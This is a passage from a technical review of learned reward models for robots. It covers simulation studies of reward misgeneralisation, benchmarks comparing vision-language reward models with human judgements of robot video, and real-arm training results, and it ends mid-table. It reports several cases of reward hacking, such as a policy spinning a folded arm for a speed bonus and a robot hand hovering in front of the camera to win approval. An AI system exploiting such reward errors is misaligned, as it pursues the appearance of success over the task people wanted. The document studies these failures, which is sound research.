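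In Reacher, the reward model correctly scored a folded arm below one that had reached the target. But speed and reward were weakly correlated in the training data, so the model also gave a small bonus for speed. The trained policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. To see how this could happen, suppose the bonus is 0.1 per unit of speed and speeds in the data go up to 2. Within the data, the bonus adds at most 0.2 and changes few rankings, but at a speed of 50 it adds 5, which may be more than reaching the target is worth.

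To check whether the reward or the training was at fault, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both policies.

| Task | Learned reward, policy trained on it | Learned reward, policy trained on the true reward | True reward, policy trained on the learned reward | True reward, policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
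| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the good policy scored lower than the bad one under the learned reward. Training was therefore not at fault, because a training failure would have left the good policy with the higher score. A better algorithm might have found behaviour with an even higher learned reward, but that reward would not have led it to settle on the good policy.

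The same check gave a different result in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The reward learned from all the comparisons scored the good policy at 816 and the policy trained on that reward at 191. It ranked the two correctly, so the failure was in the training algorithm. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

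Adding data helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set. In Reacher it rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, and in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3%.

### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and hidden variables

Some of the reward model's inputs, such as joint angles and joint speeds, did not affect the true reward. In Reacher, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these distractors, and removing them all improved it drastically. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the error came from misusing a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. An engineer who knows which inputs are irrelevant can therefore prevent only some of these failures.

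Tien and colleagues also replaced the perfect labeller with simulated people who chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, gave early events less weight, skipped pairs in which both rollouts were bad, or answered wrongly 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies became much worse. In one set of runs, the Bradley-Terry labeller got fewer than 3% of the pairs wrong. Skalse and colleagues had proved that such errors are informative when data are unlimited, but in these experiments the errors did more harm than good.

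Hidden variables caused a different failure. In a version of Feeding, the reward model received no information about the food, although the labels still depended on it. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4.0% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward also received no information about the food but succeeded in 99.0%, so the policy didn't need it. With that information restored to the reward model, the learned reward led to 97.3% success. This is far more than in the main experiment, so results on this task depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

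Sometimes a reward model has all the information it needs but does not combine it correctly. In one scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model had inputs for all of this, but neither more data nor a larger network was enough for it to learn the combination. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred improved performance drastically.

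Larger networks did not reliably help. In one case, a larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data but further from it on the trained policy's behaviour, as measured by EPIC, a distance between rewards. Tien and colleagues also penalised the policy for straying from the training data, as estimated by a classifier, but the results got worse because the policy exploited the classifier's errors too. Even fifty rounds of new comparisons on the policy's latest behaviour did not fix the failure.

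### Planted spurious features

The spurious features in these tasks arose by accident. Other experimenters add one deliberately, so that they know in advance which wrong rule the reward model might learn. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour, so size and colour explained the labels equally well. They swapped the colours for the test. The table gives the accuracy of reward models that each learned one task from camera images.

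| Task | Colours as in training | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the pulling model's 5.3% accuracy means it was consistently judging by colour. When the models were given numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, accuracy after the swap ranged from 54% for picking to 98.7% for pushing, so the swap did more harm when the model had to find the relevant feature in pixels.

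More comparisons of the same kind would not have separated size from colour. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task, the standard methods improved only marginally. Training one image-based model on all four tasks helped more, since the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. After the swap, this model was right in 53% to 87% of cases, depending on the task. Asking labellers for their reasons, the paper's proposed remedy, raised this to 96% or more.

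A planted feature misleads the learner only some of the time. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds, in three of which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In rollouts that go straight to the goal and end there, the water becomes calm when the agent arrives, although stopping anywhere would also calm it. The standard method did well in some runs and badly in others. In a grid with lava, its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a spread of 12.8. Chen and colleagues found that the methods they compared differed mainly in how often the reward model learned the spurious goal. An engineer who trains a reward model once may therefore get a good one by luck, and its good results are weak evidence that another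 model trained the same way will also be good.

### Rewards that fit their data by the wrong rule

A policy's behaviour is indirect evidence about the rule that a reward model has learned. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined reward models directly. They made learning unusually easy by training the models on the true reward for every step of an expert's rollouts, which has none of the noise and bias of human feedback.

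In Michaud and colleagues' first environment, an agent moves through a small grid to a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. The agent earns a reward of 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model received images from before and after each step. Michaud and colleagues computed a *saliency map*, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, and found that the model relied almost entirely on the image from after the step. But once the agent covers the block, that image no longer shows where the block was, so the model could not be checking whether the agent had reached it. They suspected that the model simply outputs 1 if no goal block is visible and 0 if one is.

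To test this, they gave the model scenes that could not occur in training. When they removed the goal block, the model gave a score close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second block and the agent covered one of the two, the score was close to 0. With many blocks in the scene, the score was strongly negative. The wrong rule had fitted the training data because each training scene contained exactly one block, which disappeared from view only when the agent stood on it.

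Michaud and colleagues then used this reward to train a policy in a grid with two goal blocks. The reward's scores there were badly wrong, but the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Covering one block still left fewer visible blocks than covering none, so the wrong rule still rewarded the right behaviour. They point out that the learned reward would fail catastrophically if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, since the agent would head for that object.

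They found a similar shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where the reward model relied on the score display. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, so the model relied on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest model's output much noisier. A policy trained on that output reached 540 points, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746. Relative to the true reward, the learned reward therefore did no worse without the display, the feature it had relied on most. Engineers can use saliency maps and altered scenes to find a wrong rule before training a policy on it, but they cannot tell from these methods whether the rule will lead to bad behaviour.

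### Training a new policy from a frozen reward

A learned reward can also fail in the environment where it was learned. When people compare a policy's behaviour during its training, the reward model and the policy are trained together, and the reward only has to be right about the policy's current behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore froze the finished reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy starts with random behaviour, which the old policy had long since stopped producing. If the new policy fails, they argue, the method has learned a policy but no usable reward. This matters in practice because an owner may want to reuse the reward with a newer training algorithm or a different robot.

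A HalfCheetah experiment used 2,000 comparisons with synthetic labels, collected over 50 rounds, and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds. Reward learning was repeated ten times for each setting, and five new policies were trained on each frozen reward. With more training between rounds, the original policy earned a higher true return, but the new policies earned a lower one. Choosing a setting by the original policy's return would therefore have selected the one whose rewards were worst for training new policies.

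The clips being compared may explain this. With the longest training, 8 million steps in total, nearly all the clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, they covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the longest training was accurate about good running but a poor guide for a policy just starting to learn. They did not test this directly, for example by adding clips of bad running to the data. The effect did not appear in a 10 by 10 grid world, where more training left the new policies about as good as before.

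McKinney and colleagues used a larger grid to look at the learned reward cell by cell. It had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and single reward models gave some of the outer room's cells very high scores. Some new policies did better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

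Averaging helps because the models tend to make different mistakes about cells poorly covered by their training data. Suppose the inner room is worth 10, and one model scores an outer cell at 30 while the other four score it at 0. The average is 6, so the cell no longer draws the policy away from the inner room. If all five models had learned the same wrong rule, such as rewarding a cube's colour, averaging would not correct it. Averaging an ensemble's scores is separate from using the ensemble as a warning device.

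Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repeated the retraining test in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. They corrected hand-written rewards with synthetic comparisons, and most of the corrected rewards passed the test. New policies came close to the best possible performance in all three simulations. In the glucose simulation, however, performance deteriorated when a policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair, so whether a reward passes can depend on the length of training.

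### Rewards learned from demonstrations alone

Nearly all of these experiments used comparisons or exact reward labels, but a robotics team often has only demonstrations. Comparisons at least include some bad behaviour, so learning a reward from demonstrations should be harder.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) applied the retraining test to inverse reinforcement learning. The learner received 100 rollouts from an expert policy for each of several simulated walking and hopping bodies. The basic method resembled GAIL, in which a policy and a classifier train against each other. New policies trained with the final classifier's output as their reward did poorly even in the original environment. The four-legged Ant ended with a negative return, and the other bodies stopped improving well below the expert's level. The classifier received only states, as Fu and colleagues recommended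 for transfer, but this restriction did not prevent the failure.

Sapora and colleagues trace the failure to a shortcut that saves computation. Older methods train a policy to completion every time they update the reward, so each reward has to be able to train a policy. GAIL and similar methods instead alternate small updates to the reward and the policy. Late in training, the policy is already close to the expert, so the classifier no longer has to score a new policy's clumsy early behaviour correctly. Three changes improved retraining considerably: training the classifier on the behaviour of all earlier policies, averaging five classifiers, and occasionally resetting the policy to a random state.

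They also changed the environment by replacing 5% of actions with random ones or altering limb lengths. Policies trained on the improved rewards did better in the changed environments than policies that copied the expert's actions. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, rewards learned from a single environment had transferred worse than copied actions, but those rewards could depend on the action as well as the state.

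*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) describes the same failure in a simulated arm that reaches around a wall. The expert followed a simple extra rule, such as one about its speed, and the learner had to infer a reward for that rule from 60,000 demonstrated trajectories. The policy trained alongside the reward behaved well, but a new policy trained on the learned reward did not, even with the same task and target. In the speed experiment, the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

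*f-IRL* (2020), however, reports that new policies trained from scratch on rewards from two methods, including a version of maximum entropy IRL, performed nearly as well as the expert, in some cases with only one demonstrated trajectory. A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore be reusable. Whether it is seems to depend on the algorithm, and an engineer can find out only by training a new policy on it.

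### People's labels in place of synthetic ones

Synthetic labels either follow the formula the reward model assumes or come directly from the true reward. Human labelers get tired, overlook things and disagree with one another, and it isn't obvious whether this makes the failures worse. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) kept a known true reward for scoring but used human labels for several of their reward models.

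At every step, the planner in these experiments generated 256 variations on the actions that a policy trained to imitate the data would take, simulated each for 20 steps and scored the results with the reward model. It then averaged the plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carried out the first action of the average. A temperature setting controlled how strongly the planner favoured high scores, so the experimenters could increase the optimisation pressure gradually. The planner used the simulator's own dynamics, so failures could not be caused by an incorrect dynamics model.

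The experiments on HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged hopping body, used 2,000 comparisons made by crowd workers. The experiments on an arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate used synthetic comparisons first. The table gives the true return, and the rows marked "true reward" come from a planner with a perfect reward model.

| Task and source of the reward | Gentler search | Harder search |
|---|---|---|
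| HalfCheetah, crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| HalfCheetah, true reward | 884 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 468 | 356 |
| Hopper, true reward | 575 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer, 2,000 synthetic labels | 899 | 948 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 950 | 436 |
| Plate, 2,000 synthetic labels | 977 | 319 |

On HalfCheetah, searching harder raised return when the planner used the true reward but lowered it when the planner used the learned reward, so the loss came from the learned reward. On Hopper, searching harder lowered return with both rewards, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead, too few to include the fall that ends the run. With more labels, searching harder no longer hurt performance on the drawer task, but it still did on the plate task.

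Bakshi and Bose then labelled drawer rollouts themselves, without knowing which clip was better by the true reward. One author labelled 300 pairs and, excluding pairs called ties, agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search but in none of the 20 with harder search, even though the copied policy from which the planner started had opened it every time. Adding the other author's labels, for 500 pairs in all, didn't help. On the plate task, human labels did less damage than synthetic ones. Two researchers' labels on two tasks are too few to establish whether human labels are generally worse, but they show that the failure also occurs without simulated labellers, even when nearly all the labels are correct.

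A short proof explains why accuracy on held-out comparisons gives so little protection. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the plans that the planner considers, and let s measure how unevenly the planner weights those plans. Then, measured against a random choice among the plans,

true gain ≥ estimated gain − σ × s

Equal weights make s zero, and putting all the weight on the best of 256 plans makes it about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best plan will lie roughly three standard deviations above the average. With s at 16, errors with a quarter of the scores' spread could lower the result by four standard deviations, turning the gain into a loss. This is the worst case, in which the error falls entirely on the chosen plan. But a planner that picks the highest score tends to pick plans that the model overrates, and σ refers to errors on the planner's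 own plans, which the held-out comparisons did not cover.

A robotics team cannot use these experiments to estimate how often such failures will occur, because Tien and colleagues selected tasks in which the failure occurs, and Hwang and colleagues built the coincidence into their data. The tasks are also small. The reward model for Feeding received 40 numbers and had two hidden layers, while vision-language reward models are far larger. For these larger models, *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation in simulation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained on it. However, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that good overall accuracy and a rising success rate can hide a growing number of attempts in which the robot acts on the wrong object.

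## Comparing reward models with human judgement on robot video

Researchers test reward models on real robots by comparing the models' scores for recorded attempts with people's judgements. These models are general-purpose, meaning one network scores many tasks on many robots from a video and a written instruction. The tests can show how well a model scores attempts with new scenes and objects, but not the effect of optimisation-induced shift, because the robots in the recordings were not trained on the model's scores.

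### How the models learn what failure looks like

Progress labels computed from elapsed time suit only successful attempts, so the main difference between current models is how they learn about failures.

ReWiND, a model from 2025, learns from edited copies of successful videos. Suppose a video shows a gripper carrying a mug to a desk in 10 frames, labelled 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. An edited copy might run forward to frame 8 and then backward to frame 5, so that the mug seems to approach the desk and move away again. In the version that Tian and colleagues describe, training minimises

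Σ [(r(t) − t/T)² + q(t)²]

Here r(t) is the score for frame t of the original video, T is its number of frames, and q(t) is the score for frame t of the edited copy. The first term pulls the original's scores towards the progress labels, and the second pulls the copy's scores towards zero. ReWiND also marks the position of only the first frame. Liang, Lin and colleagues note in their survey that this prevents the network from inferring progress from the frame number.

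GVL (2024) prompts a general vision-language model, such as GPT-5, to estimate how complete the task is in each video frame. It shuffles the frames first, because a model given them in order could simply output rising numbers, and then puts the estimates back in order. Since GVL adds no training, any ability to recognize failure comes from the model's pretraining.

Robo-Dopamine fine-tunes a vision-language model to compare two moments in a task and output a number between −1 and 1 for how far the robot has moved towards or away from the goal. A positive output is the share of the remaining distance covered, and a negative one is the share of existing progress lost. If progress stands at 0.5, an output of 0.4 covers 40% of the remaining half and raises progress to 0.7. An output of −0.5 would then remove half of that, leaving 0.35. The score can therefore fall when something goes wrong, provided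 the model detects it.

The two models in *RoboReward*, by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, give a whole video one score from 1 to 5. To obtain failures, the team cut some successful videos short and paired others with a new instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 if that was the instruction, a lower score if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a 1 if it was to clean the pot. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini planned the new instructions and checked the results. The training set contained 45,072 examples, including 7,337 from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot policies and score each attempt. The RoboArena examples therefore include failures that happened naturally.

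*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) made more use of natural failures. Its training set has about a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. Progress is hard to judge at each moment of a failed attempt, so the model learns from comparisons as well as progress labels. It receives two videos and predicts which one better fulfils the instruction. Some pairs contain a success and a failed attempt at the same task. Others pair a success with a video of a different task or with a partly reversed copy of itself. All videos have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

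Pairing a video with a changed instruction can teach a reward model to give a low score when a pepper is in the wrong place. But these videos, like reversed ones, show few, if any, spills, collisions or slipping grips.

### Scores from 1 to 5

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues released RoboRewardBench, a benchmark of 2,831 videos showing 14 types of robot. A video's correct score is 1 if the robot's attempt changed nothing relevant to the goal, 4 if it missed one minor requirement, and 5 if it met every requirement. The team tested 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the correct one. The table gives some of the results; 4B and 8B mean 4 and 8 billion parameters.

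| Model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The best model was off by two thirds of a level on average. For comparison, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 levels if the five scores were equally common.

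A model's overall error was a poor guide to its error on a particular robot and scene. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on a subset where an arm sets a table or makes coffee, but 1.366 on one where a two-armed PR2 robot handles objects on a table. On a set of picking and stacking tasks from Berkeley, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models, 0.395, while GPT-5 had 1.174. RoboReward 8B, which ranked first overall, had an error of 1.394 on videos of two arms unfolding a towel. A robotics team therefore can't choose a model by overall rank alone and has to test it on recordings from its own robot.

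The labels also have a weakness. One person checked each proposed score while seeing GPT-5 mini's argument for it, and could only accept or reject the score. The team discarded the rejected examples, which probably removed many ambiguous cases. GPT-5 mini's part in checking the labels may also have helped it beat the larger GPT-5.

Lee and colleagues tested what the synthetic failures contributed by training the 4B model without them. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. When they removed only the shortened videos and kept the changed instructions, the error rose to 1.075. On RoboArena, however, the error hardly changed. It was 0.806 with all the synthetic failures, 0.797 without any, and 0.813 without the shortened videos.

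This difference is partly due to how the benchmark is put together. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 videos but determines only about 4% of the overall figure, because that figure is an average over 23 subsets and RoboArena is one of them. All the other videos come from successful demonstrations, so any failures among them are synthetic. The experiment is good evidence that synthetic failures teach a model to recognise similar synthetic failures on many robots, but much weaker evidence about natural failures. All three versions of the model had trained on RoboArena's own failures, which may have been enough for that part of the test.

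*Robo2Process* (2026) reports a similar gap. Further training lowered the overall error of both RoboReward models, but the 8B model's error on RoboArena rose slightly, from 0.996 to 1.018. The starting error is well above the 0.768 in the table, so the test procedure seems to affect the error more than many of the differences between models do.

Newer models have lower errors. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, October 2026) reported an error of 0.400 for its reward model, which is part of a set of labelling tools from NVIDIA. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, had an error of 0.554.

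### Agreement with people on harder tasks

Tian and colleagues tested whether ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine rank attempts in the same order as a person, which an error on a five-point scale does not show. They took pairs of RoboArena attempts at the same task that the human evaluator had scored differently. For each model, they added up the scores over all frames of each attempt and checked whether the attempt the evaluator had scored higher also had the higher total.

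The three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the task was picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%.

A recording from Tian and colleagues' own laboratory shows a possible reason for the decline. A robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising, much as two models' scores had when the nuts spilled. The robot had reached the lid, lifted it and was moving it toward the table, as it normally would in a successful attempt. In harder tasks, people more often object to how the robot did something, and this kind of progress is a poor measure of that.

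Adding up scores may have made the models look worse than they are. Suppose a robot quickly carries a mug most of the way and drops it in the last of 10 frames. A good model might score the first nine frames at 0.8 and the last at 0, for a total of 7.2. A slower robot that succeeds, and whose scores rise evenly from 0.1 to 1, totals only 5.5. The model would count as wrong about the pair, although its final scores were right. People would also disagree about some pairs, especially if both attempts failed. Neither point explains the lid or the nuts, where the scores rose during the failure.

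### Failure examples in the prompt

Tian and colleagues blame the lack of failures in the training data. They tested this idea with GVL, because examples can go straight into its prompt without any retraining, and tried three kinds of example:

- **Text:** A language model summarised the evaluators' comments on common failures at each task, such as grasping the right object but not letting go.
- **Text and video:** They paired each description with frames from a real attempt that failed in this way.
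- **Text, video and scores:** They also showed GVL how the failed attempt should score from moment to moment.

People had not written moment-by-moment scores, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times. They kept the scores whose totals agreed with the human preference and used them for the attempt people had liked less.

Text alone brought little or no improvement. Adding video raised accuracy by about 8% on picking, placing, pushing and pulling, where failures such as missing the object are easy to see, but it was not enough for tool use. Adding scores as well raised accuracy by about 10%, even on tool use and pouring. In one recording, a robot dropped a wiper, and GVL lowered its score for that moment only when it had been given an example with scores.

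This is fairly direct evidence that failure data help, since the network stayed the same. But the examples showed common failures at the same tasks used in the test. A robot in a new home may fail in ways that nobody has recorded, and the experiment doesn't show whether examples from other tasks would help in that case.

Another explanation for the poor scores is that a camera may not show how hard a gripper presses or whether an object is about to slip. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the attempts correctly without feeling any forces, so missing sensory information cannot explain the whole problem. The reply works for the lid and the nuts, where the failure is plain on video. It is weaker for RoboArena as a whole, because its evaluators run the trials themselves and may see and hear more than the cameras record. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues accept that Robometer may miss failures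 that depend on contact forces or an unstable grasp until their effects become visible. A force sensor might remove this limit, but more failure videos would not.

### Six new scenes at three institutions

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on several hundred new recordings from six set-ups at the University of Southern California, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Texas at Dallas. None of the models had trained on these recordings, and some of the robots were absent from Robometer's training data. The team recorded successful, mediocre and failed attempts at the same tasks and checked whether each model's final scores ranked the attempts correctly.

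They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. If there are no ties, a value of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order.

| Set-up | Robometer | RoboReward 4B | Robo-Dopamine | GVL | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC, Franka arm | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
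| USC, two Koch arms | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| USC, Trossen arms | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| USC, xArm | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| MIT, Franka arm | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| UTD, SO-101 arm | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Robometer did best on average and came first or tied for first everywhere, but its results ranged from 0.48 to 0.87. Robo-Dopamine was at a disadvantage because this test left out the image of the finished task that it normally receives. ReWiND had trained on Robometer's million recordings but on average did no better than guessing, apparently because its network was too small to make use of them. A large dataset with many failures therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward model.

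Trained on RoboReward's data alone, Robometer reached 0.55, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models. Part of its lead therefore came from the training method and part from the additional recordings. To separate these effects further, the team trained versions of Robometer with and without comparisons and failed attempts. The last column gives the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts at the same task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

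| Training | Frame-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Training on comparisons produced most of the improvement even without failed attempts, because the model could still learn from reversed videos and videos of other tasks. Adding failed attempts improved the ranking further, but their final scores still averaged only about a third of the scale below those of successful attempts. An engineer who counts every score above some threshold as a success will therefore accept some failures or reject some successes.

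Another experiment suggests that the benefit of failure data depends on the training method. Fine-tuning Robometer on about 11,000 recordings of successes, failures and corrections raised its tau on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80. Fine-tuning the general network that Robometer is built on with the same recordings gave a tau of only 0.10.

The six scenes are a fair test of performance on new scenes, objects and robots. But the team chose the failures, so they may differ from the failures a policy trained on Robometer's scores would produce.

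### What frame order and average error can hide

Frame-order correlation measures how steadily a model's scores rise during a successful video. Developers like it because it requires no human labels, but any model whose scores rise with time does well on it, even one that gives every failed attempt the maximum score at the end.

In the experiments with Robometer, the correlation hardly changed while the ranking score doubled. In one scene, with the SO-101 arm, the worse model even had the higher correlation. The version trained on progress labels alone had a correlation of 0.96 and a tau of 0.53, while the full model had 0.92 and 0.87. The correlation can still reveal some faults. On the Trossen arms, it was only 0.20 for the progress-only version, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. But a high correlation on successful videos doesn't show how a model scores failed ones,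 because the test doesn't include any.

Leng and colleagues found that the gap can be large. They had people label 4,861 half-second steps in 40 recordings of two-armed robots as normal, suboptimal or failed. A step counts as failed if, for example, the robot does something destructive or makes the task impossible to finish. For each model, the table shows the share of failed steps it found alongside its results on other benchmarks.

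| Model | Error on RoboRewardBench | Frame-order correlation in new scenes | Failed steps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 0.400 | 0.996 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.997 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.993 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 | 0.986 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.871 | 0.971 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | 0.986 | 0.3% |

All seven models scored near the maximum on frame order, but all except Flora missed nearly all the failed steps. GPT-6 Astra still scored 44.8 out of 100 on identifying bad steps, close to Flora's 47.7, so it seems to have rated serious failures as suboptimal. Flora did better partly because it was trained on human labels like those used in the evaluation. Flora also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures.

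Average error has a different weakness, because it doesn't distinguish many small errors from a few large ones. Suppose two models score 100 attempts. One is off by a single level on 68 of them. The other is right about 83 and gives the top score of 5 to the remaining 17, which were complete failures. Both have an average error of 0.68. The first model's scores might still be good enough to train a robot, but a robot trained on the second model's scores could learn to fail in one of those 17 ways, because those failures earn the top score. A model with a lower average error may still make this kind of mistake. Leng and colleagues attribute Flora's advantage on RoboRewardBench to partly completed tasks, not to complete failures.

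Lee and colleagues give an example of such a large error. A robot was supposed to pull out a drawer but missed the handle and tipped to one side. The drawer stayed shut, yet Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt a 5. When they asked the model to describe the video, it wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box along. The RoboReward models make similar mistakes. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a case in which the instruction was to put an onion in a pot, but the robot left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. The correct score was 1, but the 4B and 8B models gave 4 and 5. Both had trained on videos with changed instructions, which should have taught them to check for the right object.

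Liang, Lin and colleagues deliberately selected test cases from 1,117 videos of real robots, because a random sample would contain few of the kinds they wanted to test. One test pairs successful movements with similar ones that failed. In another, the robot puts the object in the wrong place, and in a third it achieves the goal and then undoes it. The best of the 27 evaluators ranked finished attempts well enough to sort recordings, but their scores during an attempt tracked how much of it had elapsed more closely than what the robot had achieved. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting when a robot had undone its own work.

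## Training robots against learned rewards

The robots in the benchmark videos had not trained on the reward models' scores. Training on those scores is a harder test of the models, because it reinforces any behaviour they overrate. As in the simulation experiments, training a second policy on a trusted reward, such as a person's judgement or the simulator's record of the task, shows whether poor results come from the training algorithm.

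In 2017, OpenAI described the best-known early case, a robot hand that earned approval by hovering between the camera and the object. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way* that the evaluators watched from a single viewpoint, so they could not tell whether the hand was around the object or only in front of it. Because the evaluators approved of the false grasp, comparing the reward model with their judgements would not have exposed the error.

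### Large gains on real arms

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from *RoboReward*. Lee and colleagues first used three simulated tasks to test whether a reward model's accuracy on recordings predicts how well a robot learns using that model. They started with a *diffusion policy*, which produces movements by refining random noise step by step. They trained the robot with DSRL, which leaves this policy unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to a high reward.

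The rewards came from several versions of one vision-language model, from the original network to later stages of fine-tuning. Versions that were more accurate on held-out recordings produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation is strong, but almost any measure of quality would separate an untrained reward model from a trained one, so this result is less useful for choosing between two good models that make different mistakes.

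Lee and colleagues then trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling out a drawer, in settings new to it. After each attempt, the arm received a single reward from either a person, RoboReward 8B, or Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
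| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure is a success rate over 20 trials, so the gap between 80% and 90% is two trials. The gains with the person's rewards and with RoboReward 8B are far too large to be chance, but Gemini's gain on the monkey task is a single extra success. The two reward models also ranked as their errors on RoboRewardBench would suggest. But these figures count only successes, so they do not show whether training changed what the arm did when it failed.

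Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues obtained gains of similar size with Robometer, using DSRL on a different arm. After at most 45 minutes of training, success on one task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer as the reward, and reached 55% with RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to false positives. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

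### Smaller gains in simulation, and a loss on a real drawer

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report more modest results. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, on videos from 24 sources, using labels derived from elapsed time. One copy estimates progress from 0 to 1, another classifies whether the task is complete, and the third predicts which of two moments is closer to the goal. They then used these models to train a policy on simulated tasks from a benchmark outside the 24 sources.

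| Source of the reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
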